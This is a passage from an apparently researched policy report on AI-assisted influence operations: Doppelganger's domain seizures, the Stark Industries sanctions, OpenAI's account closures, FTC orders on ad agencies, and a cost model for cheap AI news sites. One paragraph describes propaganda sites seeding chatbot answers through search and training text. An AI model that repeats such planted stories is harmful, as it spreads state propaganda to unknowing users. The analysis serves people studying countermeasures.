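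Doppelganger buys advertising to attract readers, and none of these investigations suggests that it depends on selling it. Microsoft's estimate of the advertising it withheld in the EU in 2025 averages about €160 per blocked domain. At that rate, 48 domains would lose less than €8,000 a year.

### Other Russian operations

Researchers know less about who pays for the other Russian operations that have used AI. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company called "Dark Clark". Its operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and ran a supposed research institute called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not identify the sponsor but saw signs of a link to La Compania,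 reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group.

The operators used AI for little of the institute's work. People in Latin America, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians, produced much of its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The institute had paid researchers and one website, so it had little use for advertising income.

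AI was more important to Rybar, a Russian network best known for its Telegram channel about the war in Ukraine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts used to translate and write posts for Rybar. The group also supplied posts to other X and Telegram accounts that had no visible connection to Rybar, some of which seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. An operation that publishes through social media accounts has no ad space or web host to lose.

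### Why a propaganda site may need few readers

A propaganda site with few visitors can still spread its message if a search engine or chatbot picks up its text. AI companies train chatbots on text from the web, which may include the site's articles. Many chatbots also answer questions using pages they find by searching the web. If hardly anyone else has written about an invented scandal, the propaganda site may be the only source that matches the question. The chatbot may then repeat the story to someone who has never heard of the site. When several sites carry the story, independent outlets can also appear to have confirmed it.

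Some researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a large group of sites republishing Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages, works partly in this way. The evidence that Doppelganger does so is thin. DomainTools found an account named "seoadmin" in RRN's publishing software, which suggests that somebody handled search engine optimisation. But DomainTools did not check how high the pages ranked or whether any chatbot cited them. A site with few visitors may therefore have more influence than its traffic suggests, or none.

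If a state-backed site is found mainly through search, removal from Google's index could hurt it more than losing its ads or even its host. National Today lost its place in ChatGPT's answers this way, but it was a commercial content farm, and researchers have not reported a similar test on a state-backed network.

A sponsored operator also has to satisfy whoever pays. The Dark Clark operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their reports of success "cannot be taken at face value". If their superiors believed the reports, their funding could have continued even if few people saw the campaign.

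### The seizure of 32 domains

To seize the Doppelganger domains, the Justice Department relied on US sanctions, which forbid Americans to supply goods or services to anyone on the sanctions list. It therefore did not have to prove that any article on the sites was false. Kiriyenko had been on the list since March 2021, and the Treasury added Social Design Agency, Structura and their leaders in March 2024. The operators bought domains from American companies that did not know who their customers were. The FBI agent argued that these purchases broke the sanctions, and that sending money into the United States to pay for the domains was therefore a form of money laundering, which allowed the government to seize them. For the sites that imitated real news outlets, the government also relied on trademark law.

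Kiriyenko's role was probably important to this argument because most of the 32 domains were older than the 2024 sanctions. Only eight dated from 2024, according to CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites*. Sanctions law would not have worked against the teenagers in Veles, who were not on any sanctions list.

All 12 replacement domains that DFRLab found reused the names of seized sites with a different ending, such as .cc instead of .com. The operators registered some of them within seconds of each other, and most of the sites were online within 24 hours. By comparison, 8chan was mostly offline for about three months after its providers dropped it. The new sites carried the old articles and used the same Google Analytics accounts, so the same people almost certainly ran them. All but one used Namecheap, an American company, so the operators had gone straight back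 to a supplier that American courts could reach.

DFRLab counted the articles on the 12 sites and found that they were publishing at about the same rate a month after the seizure as before it. This is good evidence that the seizure did not interrupt those sites, but the count does not cover the other 20 domains. If those never returned, the network may have published considerably less, but they may also have returned under names that DFRLab did not find.

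The effect on readership is unknown. DFRLab had no figures for visits before or after the seizure, though it found no sign that the new sites were getting much attention on social media, where X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. The government now controlled the old addresses, so the operators could not redirect visitors and old links no longer worked. Losing those addresses would have mattered more to a forum like 8chan, whose users returned every day, than to a network that found readers through new posts and ads.

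DomainTools found the network still running in March 2026, 18 months after the seizure. The operators had registered its 48 domains mainly in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. The second burst came just after the seizure but also just before the US election, so some of the new domains may have been meant for the election campaign rather than as replacements.

One round of seizures is weak evidence of what repeated seizures could achieve. The Daily Stormer's audience shrank as the site lost one domain after another, and a government could try the same against Doppelganger. But the document supporting the September 2024 seizure ran to 277 pages, including exhibits, and the operators responded in a day.

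### Sanctions on Stark Industries

Two Moldovan brothers, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti, registered the hosting company Stark Industries Solutions in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Stark resold the services of PQ.Hosting, which the brothers also owned. Its servers reportedly hosted websites tied to RRN, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers for helping Russian state-backed groups carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation.

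By then much of the business had moved. *One Step Ahead*, by the security company Recorded Future, traced the changes through company records and the public register of internet addresses. Each host controls blocks of numerical addresses that browsers use to find its customers' servers. If the host transfers the blocks and the servers to a new company, the customers' sites can stay online, and the customers may not have to change anything.

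| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 February | UFO Hosting registers as a company in Russia |
| 13 April | Stark transfers most of the address blocks that UFO Hosting would be using in May |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe reports that the EU plans to sanction the brothers |
| 13–16 May | A new entity, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the register and takes over Stark's network |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers |
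| 29 May | PQ.Hosting announces that all its services have moved to a new brand, THE.Hosting, which names a Dutch company, WorkTitans, as its legal entity |
| 23–24 June | WorkTitans registers a network of its own |

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" and found no lasting disruption. The leak to Radio Free Europe gave the owners 12 days' notice, but it cannot explain the transfers in April. Recorded Future believes the owners had probably expected sanctions for some time. The owners may also have had another reason for moving their Russian servers to a Russian company.

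The EU may have made evasion easier by leaving PQ.Hosting off its sanctions list. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that the EU sanctioned PQ.Hosting too, but Recorded Future reports that it did not. Recorded Future is probably right, because it reproduces the details of the listing, which show only Stark and the brothers as sanctioned and PQ.Hosting as a related business.

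It is less clear how many customers stayed. PQ.Hosting announced that it had transferred all its services, but Recorded Future tracked address blocks, not the customers who rented them. An anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article, who runs servers, reported that malicious traffic from Stark's network had dropped sharply and moved to unrelated hosts rather than to Stark's successors. If this one person's impression is right, the sanctions frightened some customers away, but they quickly found other hosts.

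The sanctions had a larger effect a year later. In May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers because it suspected the men of breaking the sanctions by helping Stark keep operating through a Dutch company. Reporters identified the companies involved as WorkTitans and MIRhosting, a host that supplied WorkTitans with space, power and connections. MIRhosting denied the allegations and temporarily suspended its services to WorkTitans. The investigation was still going on in June 2026, and no court had convicted anyone, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026).

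Unlike a private cut-off, sanctions can make it a crime for another company to take on the customer, which gave the Dutch authorities grounds to seize equipment and arrest people. But the authorities acted a year after the listing, so Stark's successors had time to serve customers and prepare for trouble.

The raid probably did little harm to Doppelganger. Two months earlier, DomainTools had found that many of the network's sites were behind Cloudflare. Much of the underlying hosting was on Google's cloud service, and it was not concentrated in Russian networks. The operators evidently did not need a bulletproof host for these sites. Large American companies could therefore have dropped the sites, if they had been able to identify the operators among their millions of customers.

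### Account closures at OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2026 report covered Dark Clark and an Iranian campaign. The Iranian campaign's operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles in English and write emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, Antoniuk reports. The first appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few views, likes or replies. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial company with a client, but could not identify either.

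OpenAI measures the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A campaign in category 1 stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. In category 4, the news media pick up a campaign's content, and in category 5, prominent people repeat or respond to it. Category 6 campaigns cause a policy change or another concrete response, or call for violence. The earliest ratings in the table come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Chinese campaign appears in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

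| Operation | Date of OpenAI's report | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | May 2024 | 2 or lower |
| Chinese campaign against American data centres | June 2026 | 1 |
| Iranian social media comments | October 2026 | 2 |
| Iranian articles under invented names | October 2026 | 4 |
| Dark Clark | October 2026 | 5 |

Dark Clark was the first category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose legacy Poles and Ukrainians still dispute. Bot Mutiny describes how newspapers in Peru and Poland carried the story, some of them quoting a Polish member of the European Parliament. Other fakes from the campaign spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and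 official denials.

The high ratings are evidence of reach, not persuasion. A campaign can move up the scale because one politician comments on it, even to condemn it. Nobody seems to have measured whether anyone in Peru or Poland changed their mind about Ukraine. The Iranian articles are also hard to judge. One outlet that published them had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. Some appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

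The Russian fakes succeeded because journalists reported them, so the rise from category 2 to category 5 does not show that AI has made these operations more effective. OpenAI wrote that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Among the 30 covert operations it had exposed since 2024, those that got their material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

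AI may have mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But a human editor or another company's model could provide the same help.

### What closing an account achieves

The operators lost access to ChatGPT when OpenAI closed their accounts, but they kept their websites, their employees and their contacts with editors. The Dark Clark operators had already found a way around OpenAI's ban on users in Russia, so they could presumably open new accounts. No count exists of what either campaign published after October 2026 to compare with the months before.

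One earlier case shows that closing accounts does not keep a determined operator away. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later it closed another set of the operation's accounts, which were now targeting Africa and the UK, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). The operation appeared to be the work of a marketing company, and its operators had also tried to make videos with AI tools from companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the groups it disrupted were using several companies' models. A closure by one company is therefore likely to cause only a short delay unless the others act at about the same time.

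Even if every AI company cooperated, operators could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without an account that a company could close. The tasks in these campaigns, such as translating posts, correcting English and writing short comments, do not obviously need the most advanced models. The operators would have to pay for computers and someone to run them, but a state or a commercial contractor could afford that far more easily than a teenager with two websites.

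Many operators have nevertheless kept using American services. The Chinese group behind the data centre campaign used ChatGPT rather than a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not tell why, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English or was more convenient. If so, losing access would make operators' work somewhat worse or slower. But OpenAI's reports cover only operators who use its products, so they cannot show how many have already moved to models on their own computers.

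The most valuable result of these cases may be the information OpenAI gathered before it closed the accounts. Because the Dark Clark operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, OpenAI could read what they claimed to have done and connect the Social Research Center to people in Russia. After publication, the center's employees could learn who they had been working for, and editors could check whether they had published any of the seven invented journalists. Similarly, in 2026 an investigation of AI-generated posts led OpenAI to a fake think tank that had copied academic work and hidden its Russian origins. Such operators would lose little by switching to open-weight models, but the switch would deprive investigators of one of their best sources.

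## US pressure on intermediaries not to exclude publishers

Since 2024, refusing a customer over false or political content has become legally riskier in the United States, above all for advertising agencies. By late 2026, the largest agencies were all under orders not to apply their own lists of misinformation sites. Individual advertisers can still choose to avoid any site, and the orders do not cover Google's ad network or any web host.

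### The end of GARM

Large advertisers usually pay an agency to decide where their ads appear. In 2018 the six largest agency groups wrote a shared "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content that no advertiser should fund, such as piracy and spam. In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which represents companies that buy ads, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). GARM adopted a version of the floor and added misinformation to it in June 2022. The *Complaint* (2026) filed against three of the agencies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, gives this history. The FTC chose its evidence to show collusion, and no trial has tested it.

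A House committee began investigating GARM in 2023 and concluded in July 2024 that its conduct was probably illegal. In August, X sued the WFA and several large advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. The WFA closed GARM on 9 August 2024, before any court had ruled. The FTC's *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) quotes the WFA's explanation that the allegations misconstrued GARM's purpose and had drained its finances.

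On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in Dallas, Jane Boyle, dismissed X's lawsuit accusing advertisers of an illegal boycott (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She found that X had not stated an "antitrust injury" (MediaPost, *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*), which is harm of the kind that competition law exists to prevent. Losing customers is not enough by itself. Boyle also dismissed a similar suit by the video site Rumble without deciding its merits, finding that the case had "nothing to do with Texas" (JURIST, *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*).

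X and the WFA settled on appeal in July 2026. In its announcement, WFA (2026) promised not to restart GARM, the advertisers' alliance, or form anything similar. The other terms are secret, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*. The alliance is therefore permanently closed, although its opponents never proved in court that it had broken the law.

### The Omnicom order and its limits

In June 2025 the FTC agreed to let Omnicom, the third-largest agency group by revenue, buy the fourth-largest, Interpublic. Ferguson argued that reducing the number of large agencies from six to five would make collusion easier, and that agencies had already cooperated to steer money away from certain publishers. The FTC therefore attached conditions to the $13.5 billion deal. It approved the final conditions 2–0, with one commissioner recused (FTC, 2025).

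The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 26 September 2025 bars Omnicom from using three criteria to choose between publishers for its clients in the United States: political or ideological viewpoints, adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party, and commitment to diversity. The first criterion includes judgements about whether news is true, such as calling it "misinformation". MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* reports that this wording about truth was new in the final version and appeared to broaden the June draft.

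| What Omnicom might do | Does the order allow it? |
|---|---|
| Apply its own list of misinformation sites to all its clients | No |
| Place clients' ads by an outside rater's scores for journalistic standards | No, unless the client asks |
| Exclude a site because one client told it to | Yes |
| Offer that client's political exclusion list to another client | No |
| Exclude a site for fraudulent content | Yes |
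| Avoid a publisher because the law requires it | Yes |

The order lasts ten years. For the first five, Omnicom must file annual reports that include how often each publisher appears on clients' exclusion lists "based on political ideology", and a monitor will check its compliance.

The FTC then extended these limits to the other agencies. On 15 April 2026 it sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and all three settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing, according to Law360's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is A Risk* (2026). Havas, the last of the six, settled later in the year, and a court has approved its order too (FTC). The six groups handled 52% of advertisers' US media spending in 2023 ($81 billion of $155 billion).

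WPP got slightly looser terms than Omnicom. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) lets WPP use a list that it "acquired, or adopted" at a client's direction, which should cover a list bought from a rating company. Omnicom's order mentions only lists "developed" at a client's direction.

The FTC's case avoids the weakness in X's, which was based on X's own lost advertising. The FTC argued instead that the agencies had harmed advertisers by no longer competing to offer them better or cheaper ways to avoid bad sites. Every agency settled, so no judge has decided whether this argument is right.

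The effect on misinformation sites' income is unknown. The FTC alleged that conservative publishers had suffered "dramatic declines" in ad sales after GARM added its misinformation category, but gave no figures. The orders bind agencies that buy ads, not the companies that sell publishers' ad space, so Google can still expel a publisher from AdSense under its own rules.

### Banks and payment companies

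On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", that told bank regulators to act against financial institutions that refuse customers over their political or religious beliefs or a lawful line of business. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the order as prohibiting such refusals, although executive orders instruct government agencies, not banks. The order also told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. Banks had cited this risk when dropping controversial customers, and critics said regulators had used it to pressure them to do so.

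The FTC joined this effort in spring 2026, when Ferguson wrote to the chief executives of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. He warned that dropping a customer could break consumer law if it went against the company's own terms of service or the customer's "reasonable expectations" (FTC). PayPal's user agreement lets it drop a customer for any reason, so customers' reasonable expectations could matter more than the terms. The FTC also warned Visa and Mastercard about ignoring such refusals of service by their member banks, according to American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking*.

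These letters warn the four but do not find that any of them broke the law. Even so, a payment company earns little in fees from a small fake-news site and may now lose a great deal by refusing it. It also risks punishment if it serves fraudulent merchants, because the FTC has taken action against payment firms that helped merchants defraud consumers. A payment company is therefore safest refusing a site when it can document the refusal as a response to fraud.

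### The inquiries into Media Matters and NewsGuard

The FTC also investigated groups whose research advertisers use. In May 2025 it sent document demands to Media Matters, the liberal monitoring group, and to NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, the demand to Media Matters covered the group's budgets, its studies of digital advertising, the data and code behind them, and its communications with anyone about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation.

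Media Matters sued, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting on X. On 15 August 2025 a judge blocked the demand, writing that the case "presents a straightforward First Amendment violation" (Media Matters, 2025). The appeals court left the block in place that October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). Groups from across the political spectrum supported Media Matters on appeal, including FIRE and the ACLU (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026) and the free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which cited a unanimous 2026 Supreme Court ruling that subpoenas can cause First Amendment harm.

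NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026 over the demand for its documents and the Omnicom order, which NewsGuard said kept a large group of customers from using its ratings. The FTC accused NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It denied retaliating and said NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Law360, *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*).

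In April 2026, within days of settling with the three agencies, the FTC withdrew its demands for documents from Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). It no longer needed the documents for its case against the agencies, but it had also been losing to Media Matters in court.

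The withdrawal did not end NewsGuard's case, because the Omnicom order remained. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that a judge had denied the company a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm. On appeal, NewsGuard argued that the FTC was restricting its speech by burdening it financially (MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026)). By early October 2026, the appeals judges had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. There is no sign of a ruling since.

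### What officials may ask of a company

The First Amendment restricts the government, so PayPal can drop a publisher on its own initiative without violating it, but an official who forces PayPal to do so may violate it. Two cases illustrate the distinction.

*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) arose from letters that Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, sent to Visa and Mastercard in June 2015. Dart believed that the "adult" section of Backpage, a classified advertising site, promoted prostitution and trafficking. Writing on official letterhead, he demanded that the companies stop letting people use their cards to buy ads on the site. The letters referred to the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact for follow-up. Both companies dropped Backpage within days.

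A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. It held that an official may not shut down a channel of expression by threatening to use government power, even if the official has no direct authority over the company. Dart could still denounce Backpage publicly and enforce the law against actual crimes. The injunction applied to Dart, not to the card companies, so they did not have to take Backpage back. In 2018 federal authorities seized the site in a criminal case, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering.

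*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she published letters urging these companies to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. The NRA also alleged that Vullo privately told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook other violations if it stopped working with gun groups.

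The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The case was at an early stage, so the Court had to assume they were true. To decide whether an official persuaded or coerced someone, courts consider the wording and tone of the message, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. Some of the insurance that the NRA promoted was illegal in New York, and Vullo was entitled to act against it, but she could not use that power to punish the NRA's advocacy.

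An official can send an ad network evidence that a Russian contractor runs a site in its network, ask it to investigate, and criticise it publicly if it does nothing, but cannot offer to approve the network's merger if it drops a lawful publisher.

An FTC order attached conditions to a merger to stop the exclusion of publishers. Ferguson defends the order by saying that it restrains only collusion and ready-made exclusion lists, and doesn't force anyone's ads to appear anywhere. NewsGuard's supporters see the FTC's conduct as the same offence as in *Vullo*, because an official who disliked NewsGuard's ratings put pressure on its customers. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* makes this argument about the document demand, citing Ferguson's public statements about the company. The argument is weaker against the order, because preventing competitors from colluding is part of the FTC's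 job. But the order also restricts lists that one ad agency makes by itself, which is harder to justify as a measure against collusion.

### Who should decide which publishers get ads?

Critics' argument against these exclusions is strongest when a few companies act together. If one agency refuses a popular site for poor reasons, a competitor can buy the space and offer its clients a larger audience. American Action Forum points out that competition does not constrain a coordinated refusal in this way. A publisher that falls below a standard shared by half the market has no obvious way to appeal, even if everything it publishes is lawful.

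The evidence against GARM includes an agency association executive's remark that agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety. The FTC also alleges that agencies discussed widening the floor in 2020 to cover disputes over abortion, gun control and immigration. In 2021 GARM's leader allegedly cited Breitbart as an example when proposing to add "willfully misleading" content to the definition of misinformation. The example does not prove a political motive, but a definition that covers selective use of true facts gives raters wide discretion.

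Raters also make mistakes. One list of fake-news sites that researchers have used included the Babylon Bee, a satire site. It is harder to tell whether raters are politically biased, because lower average scores for conservative sites could reflect either bias or less accurate reporting. A fairer test would have reviewers with different political views check the same articles without knowing who published them.

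Defenders reply that advertisers are free to choose where their ads appear, and that hardly any can inspect thousands of sites themselves. In *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* (2025), the technology policy campaign group Public Knowledge argued that the order pushes this work onto advertisers and falsely assumes that politics drives exclusions. It also complained that the FTC had ignored the merger's likelier effects on competition. The FTC's claim that the common standard harmed advertisers is also harder to defend because GARM belonged to the advertisers' own trade body.

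The defenders' strongest point is that advertisers often fund false stories without knowing it, as Ahmad and colleagues found. An agency may now exclude sites that publish such stories if its client asks, but a client that does not know it is funding them is unlikely to ask.

Both sides accept that an individual advertiser may refuse to fund a site. They disagree about whether an agency may refuse on behalf of clients who have given no instructions. The critics are more convincing about secret agreements between competitors than about a single agency that openly offers an exclusion list and lets clients decline it.

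### Would rules about conduct be safer?

A company can avoid much of this dispute by acting on how a publisher behaves instead of whether its stories are true. The American measures allow for this, since the agency orders exempt fraudulent content and the FTC's letters to payment companies concern "law-abiding" customers. Sanctions law goes further and requires American companies to refuse service to operators on a sanctions list.

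Rules about a publisher's identity would cover many of the operators who use AI. Doppelganger's operators were under sanctions and imitated real newspapers, and AI content farms have published under the names of invented reporters. A site that hides its identity by selling ads through a dark pool deceives advertisers, and a company can act on that without reading the site's articles. Google adopted such a rule in 2016, against publishers that misrepresented themselves.

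The same rules would not cover Infowars, which published false claims under its owner's name. Their scope is also partly unclear, because the agency orders do not define "fraudulent content". Fraud usually means deceiving people to obtain money or property, so an invented story that readers see for free may not count. Requiring publishers to name themselves would harm dissidents who write anonymously for their safety, whereas banning impersonation would not.

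Adopting a rating company's conduct rule is riskier for an ad agency than writing its own. For example, NewsGuard checks whether a site discloses who owns it. That check is unrelated to the site's politics, but it could still count as a journalistic standard "set by a Third Party", which Omnicom may not use without a client's instruction.

Conduct rules can also serve as a pretext for suppressing speech. Dart cited money laundering and Vullo had real insurance violations to pursue, but the courts still examined their aims. A private company does not face the same constitutional test, but its critics will ask whether it checks left-wing and right-wing sites equally. Google kept secret the names of the sites it expelled in 2016, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done so.

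## What changes when content costs almost nothing

When content costs almost nothing, a commercial site recovers its set-up costs sooner, and a sponsor can run more sites on the same budget. In the illustrative models below, the commercial site breaks even in 12 days instead of a month, and the sponsor can run about twice as many sites. But both kinds of operator still have to find readers, and AI has not made that easier.

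### The cases side by side

In this table, a "committed" operator is one who believes in the content but still needs money to publish it.

| Case and service withdrawn | Operator | Income | Traffic | Output | Time to return | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veles sites, 2016–18: Google ads, then Facebook pages | Commercial | Fell, amounts unknown | Probably fell with the pages | Boris quit; larger sites lasted until 2018 | Some never stopped | Weak |
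| Return of Kings, 2017–18: ads, PayPal | Committed | Down over 80% | Down by half | Stopped | Never | Weak |
| Infowars, 2018: PayPal, social media | Committed, with a store | Higher by 2021 | Audience halved at first | Continued | No break | Moderate |
| WikiLeaks, 2010: PayPal, cards | Committed | Donations down 84–89% in 2011 | Unknown | Paused, resumed in 2012 | 19 months for cards | Moderate |
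| Daily Stormer, 2017: domains, attack protection | Committed | Unknown | Much lower in the end | Continued until 2026 | Quick, but unstable | Moderate |
| 8chan, 2019: domain, attack protection | Forum | Unknown | Much lower | Unknown | About three months | Moderate |
| Parler, 2021: hosting, app stores | Social network | Unknown | Down by more than half in a year | Unknown | About five weeks | Strong on where users went |
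| Kiwi Farms, 2022: attack protection | Forum | Unknown | Down by half | Down by half | 15 days offline in all | Strong, but short-term |
| Sites under the EU code, 2022–24: ad accounts | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak on cause |
| Counterfeit software shops, 2011: card accounts | Commercial | Card sales nearly ended | Unknown | Most closed | Unclear | Moderate |
| Spam pharmacies, 2011: card accounts | Commercial | Costs rose | Unknown | Most kept selling | Usually by the next test purchase | Strong on accounts |
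| Booters, 2014: PayPal | Commercial | Unknown | Unknown | 7 of 23 closed | Varied | Moderate |
| Pirate sites, 2016: EU ad services | Commercial | Unknown | No fall | Unknown | Most kept their ads | Strong |
| Brown Brothers Media, 2026: Google search and news | Commercial, AI | Unknown | Unknown | Stopped | Not by early October | Weak |
| Doppelganger, 2024: 32 domains | Sponsored | Hardly relevant | Unknown | Unchanged at 12 sites | A day | Strong for those 12 |

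Only Return of Kings, Infowars and WikiLeaks have usable income figures. The best figures for output come from Kiwi Farms and Doppelganger, where income mattered little. No case has good data on both, so none reliably shows how much a given loss of income reduces a publisher's output.

Losing income seems to have reduced output most at publishers that paid people to produce their content, such as Return of Kings and WikiLeaks. Kiwi Farms and the pirate sites get their content free, and the Russian state pays for Doppelganger's. A commercial operator who uses a language model has no writers to pay, so losing income should reduce their output less. The evidence is only a handful of cases, and both Return of Kings and WikiLeaks had other problems at the time.

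### How long a commercial site must survive

A simple model shows how much cheaper content could matter. Its figures are illustrative. Suppose a site earns $600 a month from ads, costs $200 to set up and costs $100 a month to promote. The number of months it must survive to break even is:

set-up cost ÷ (monthly income − promotion − content)

If content costs $300 a month, the site makes $200 a month and recovers its set-up cost in one month. If content costs $3 a month, the site makes $497 a month and recovers its set-up cost in about 12 days.

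| Change | Content per month | Set-up cost | Income per month | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers | $300 | $200 | $600 | 30 |
| AI content | $3 | $200 | $600 | 12 |
| AI content, stricter checks on payees | $3 | $500 | $600 | 30 |
| AI content, more competition | $3 | $200 | $303 | 30 |

If an ad network drops the site after exactly a month, the owner who paid writers has made no profit, while the owner who used AI has made $297. Ad networks could make AI sites take a month to break even by raising the set-up cost to about $500, for example by checking the identity of the people they pay. Competition could have the same effect if AI sites became so numerous that each earned half as much.

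Cheap content also helps a site survive a partial loss of income. The site with paid writers costs $400 a month to run, and the AI site costs $103. If both lose four-fifths of their income, about as much as Return of Kings lost, each is left with $120 a month. The site with paid writers then loses $280 a month and will probably close. The AI site still makes $17 a month, so its owner has no financial reason to take it down.

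### How many sites a sponsor can keep running

A sponsored operator does not need to break even, so the number of sites it can run depends on its budget. Suppose the operator has $10,000 a month, the sites earn nothing, and providers remove each site after a month. With paid writers, each site costs $200 to replace, $100 to promote and $300 to fill with content, or $600 a month, so the budget supports about 17 sites. AI reduces the content cost to $3 and the total to $303, so the same budget supports 33 sites.

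If providers remove sites after half a month instead, the operator has to pay the set-up cost twice a month.

| Content per site per month | Sites lasting a month | Sites lasting half a month | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 17 | 12 or 13 | 25% |
| $3 | 33 | 20 | 40% |

Faster removal reduces the number of AI sites by a larger proportion because replacing sites now accounts for two-thirds of the operator's costs, up from one-third. But the operator can still run 20 sites, compared with 17 before AI. Providers would have to remove sites after about 12 days to bring the number back to 17.

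More sites do not necessarily mean more influence. Instead of adding 16 sites, an operator could keep 17 and spend the savings on promotion, which would raise each site's promotion budget from $100 to almost $400 a month. This would probably reach more people than new sites that nobody visits.

AI may also increase the number of operators. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations.

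### What an AI news site costs

The set-up cost of $200 is realistic. In The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), a journalist at NewsGuard described buying a fully automated news site in two days. He paid a freelance developer in Pakistan $80 and spent another $25 on the domain and hosting. Other developers charged between $30 and $350. A reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for a similar site, which published 53 articles in one day.

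The Wall Street Journal site, Buckeye State Press, rewrote local news from Ohio to favour one candidate for the US Senate. The journalist later switched it to the other candidate by changing a few words in the instructions. He estimated running costs of about $5 a month for hosting and $3 or less for 50 to 100 articles a day. With these costs and the model's assumed income and promotion, the site would break even in about six days. The more expensive 404 Media site would take about 22 days if its running costs were the same.

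However, the test did not show that such a site could earn $600 a month. The journalist kept the test site behind a password to avoid misleading anyone, so it had no readers or ad income. Many of its articles were also absurd. One turned a woman's obituary into praise for the candidate, and another invented his support for high-school basketball players.

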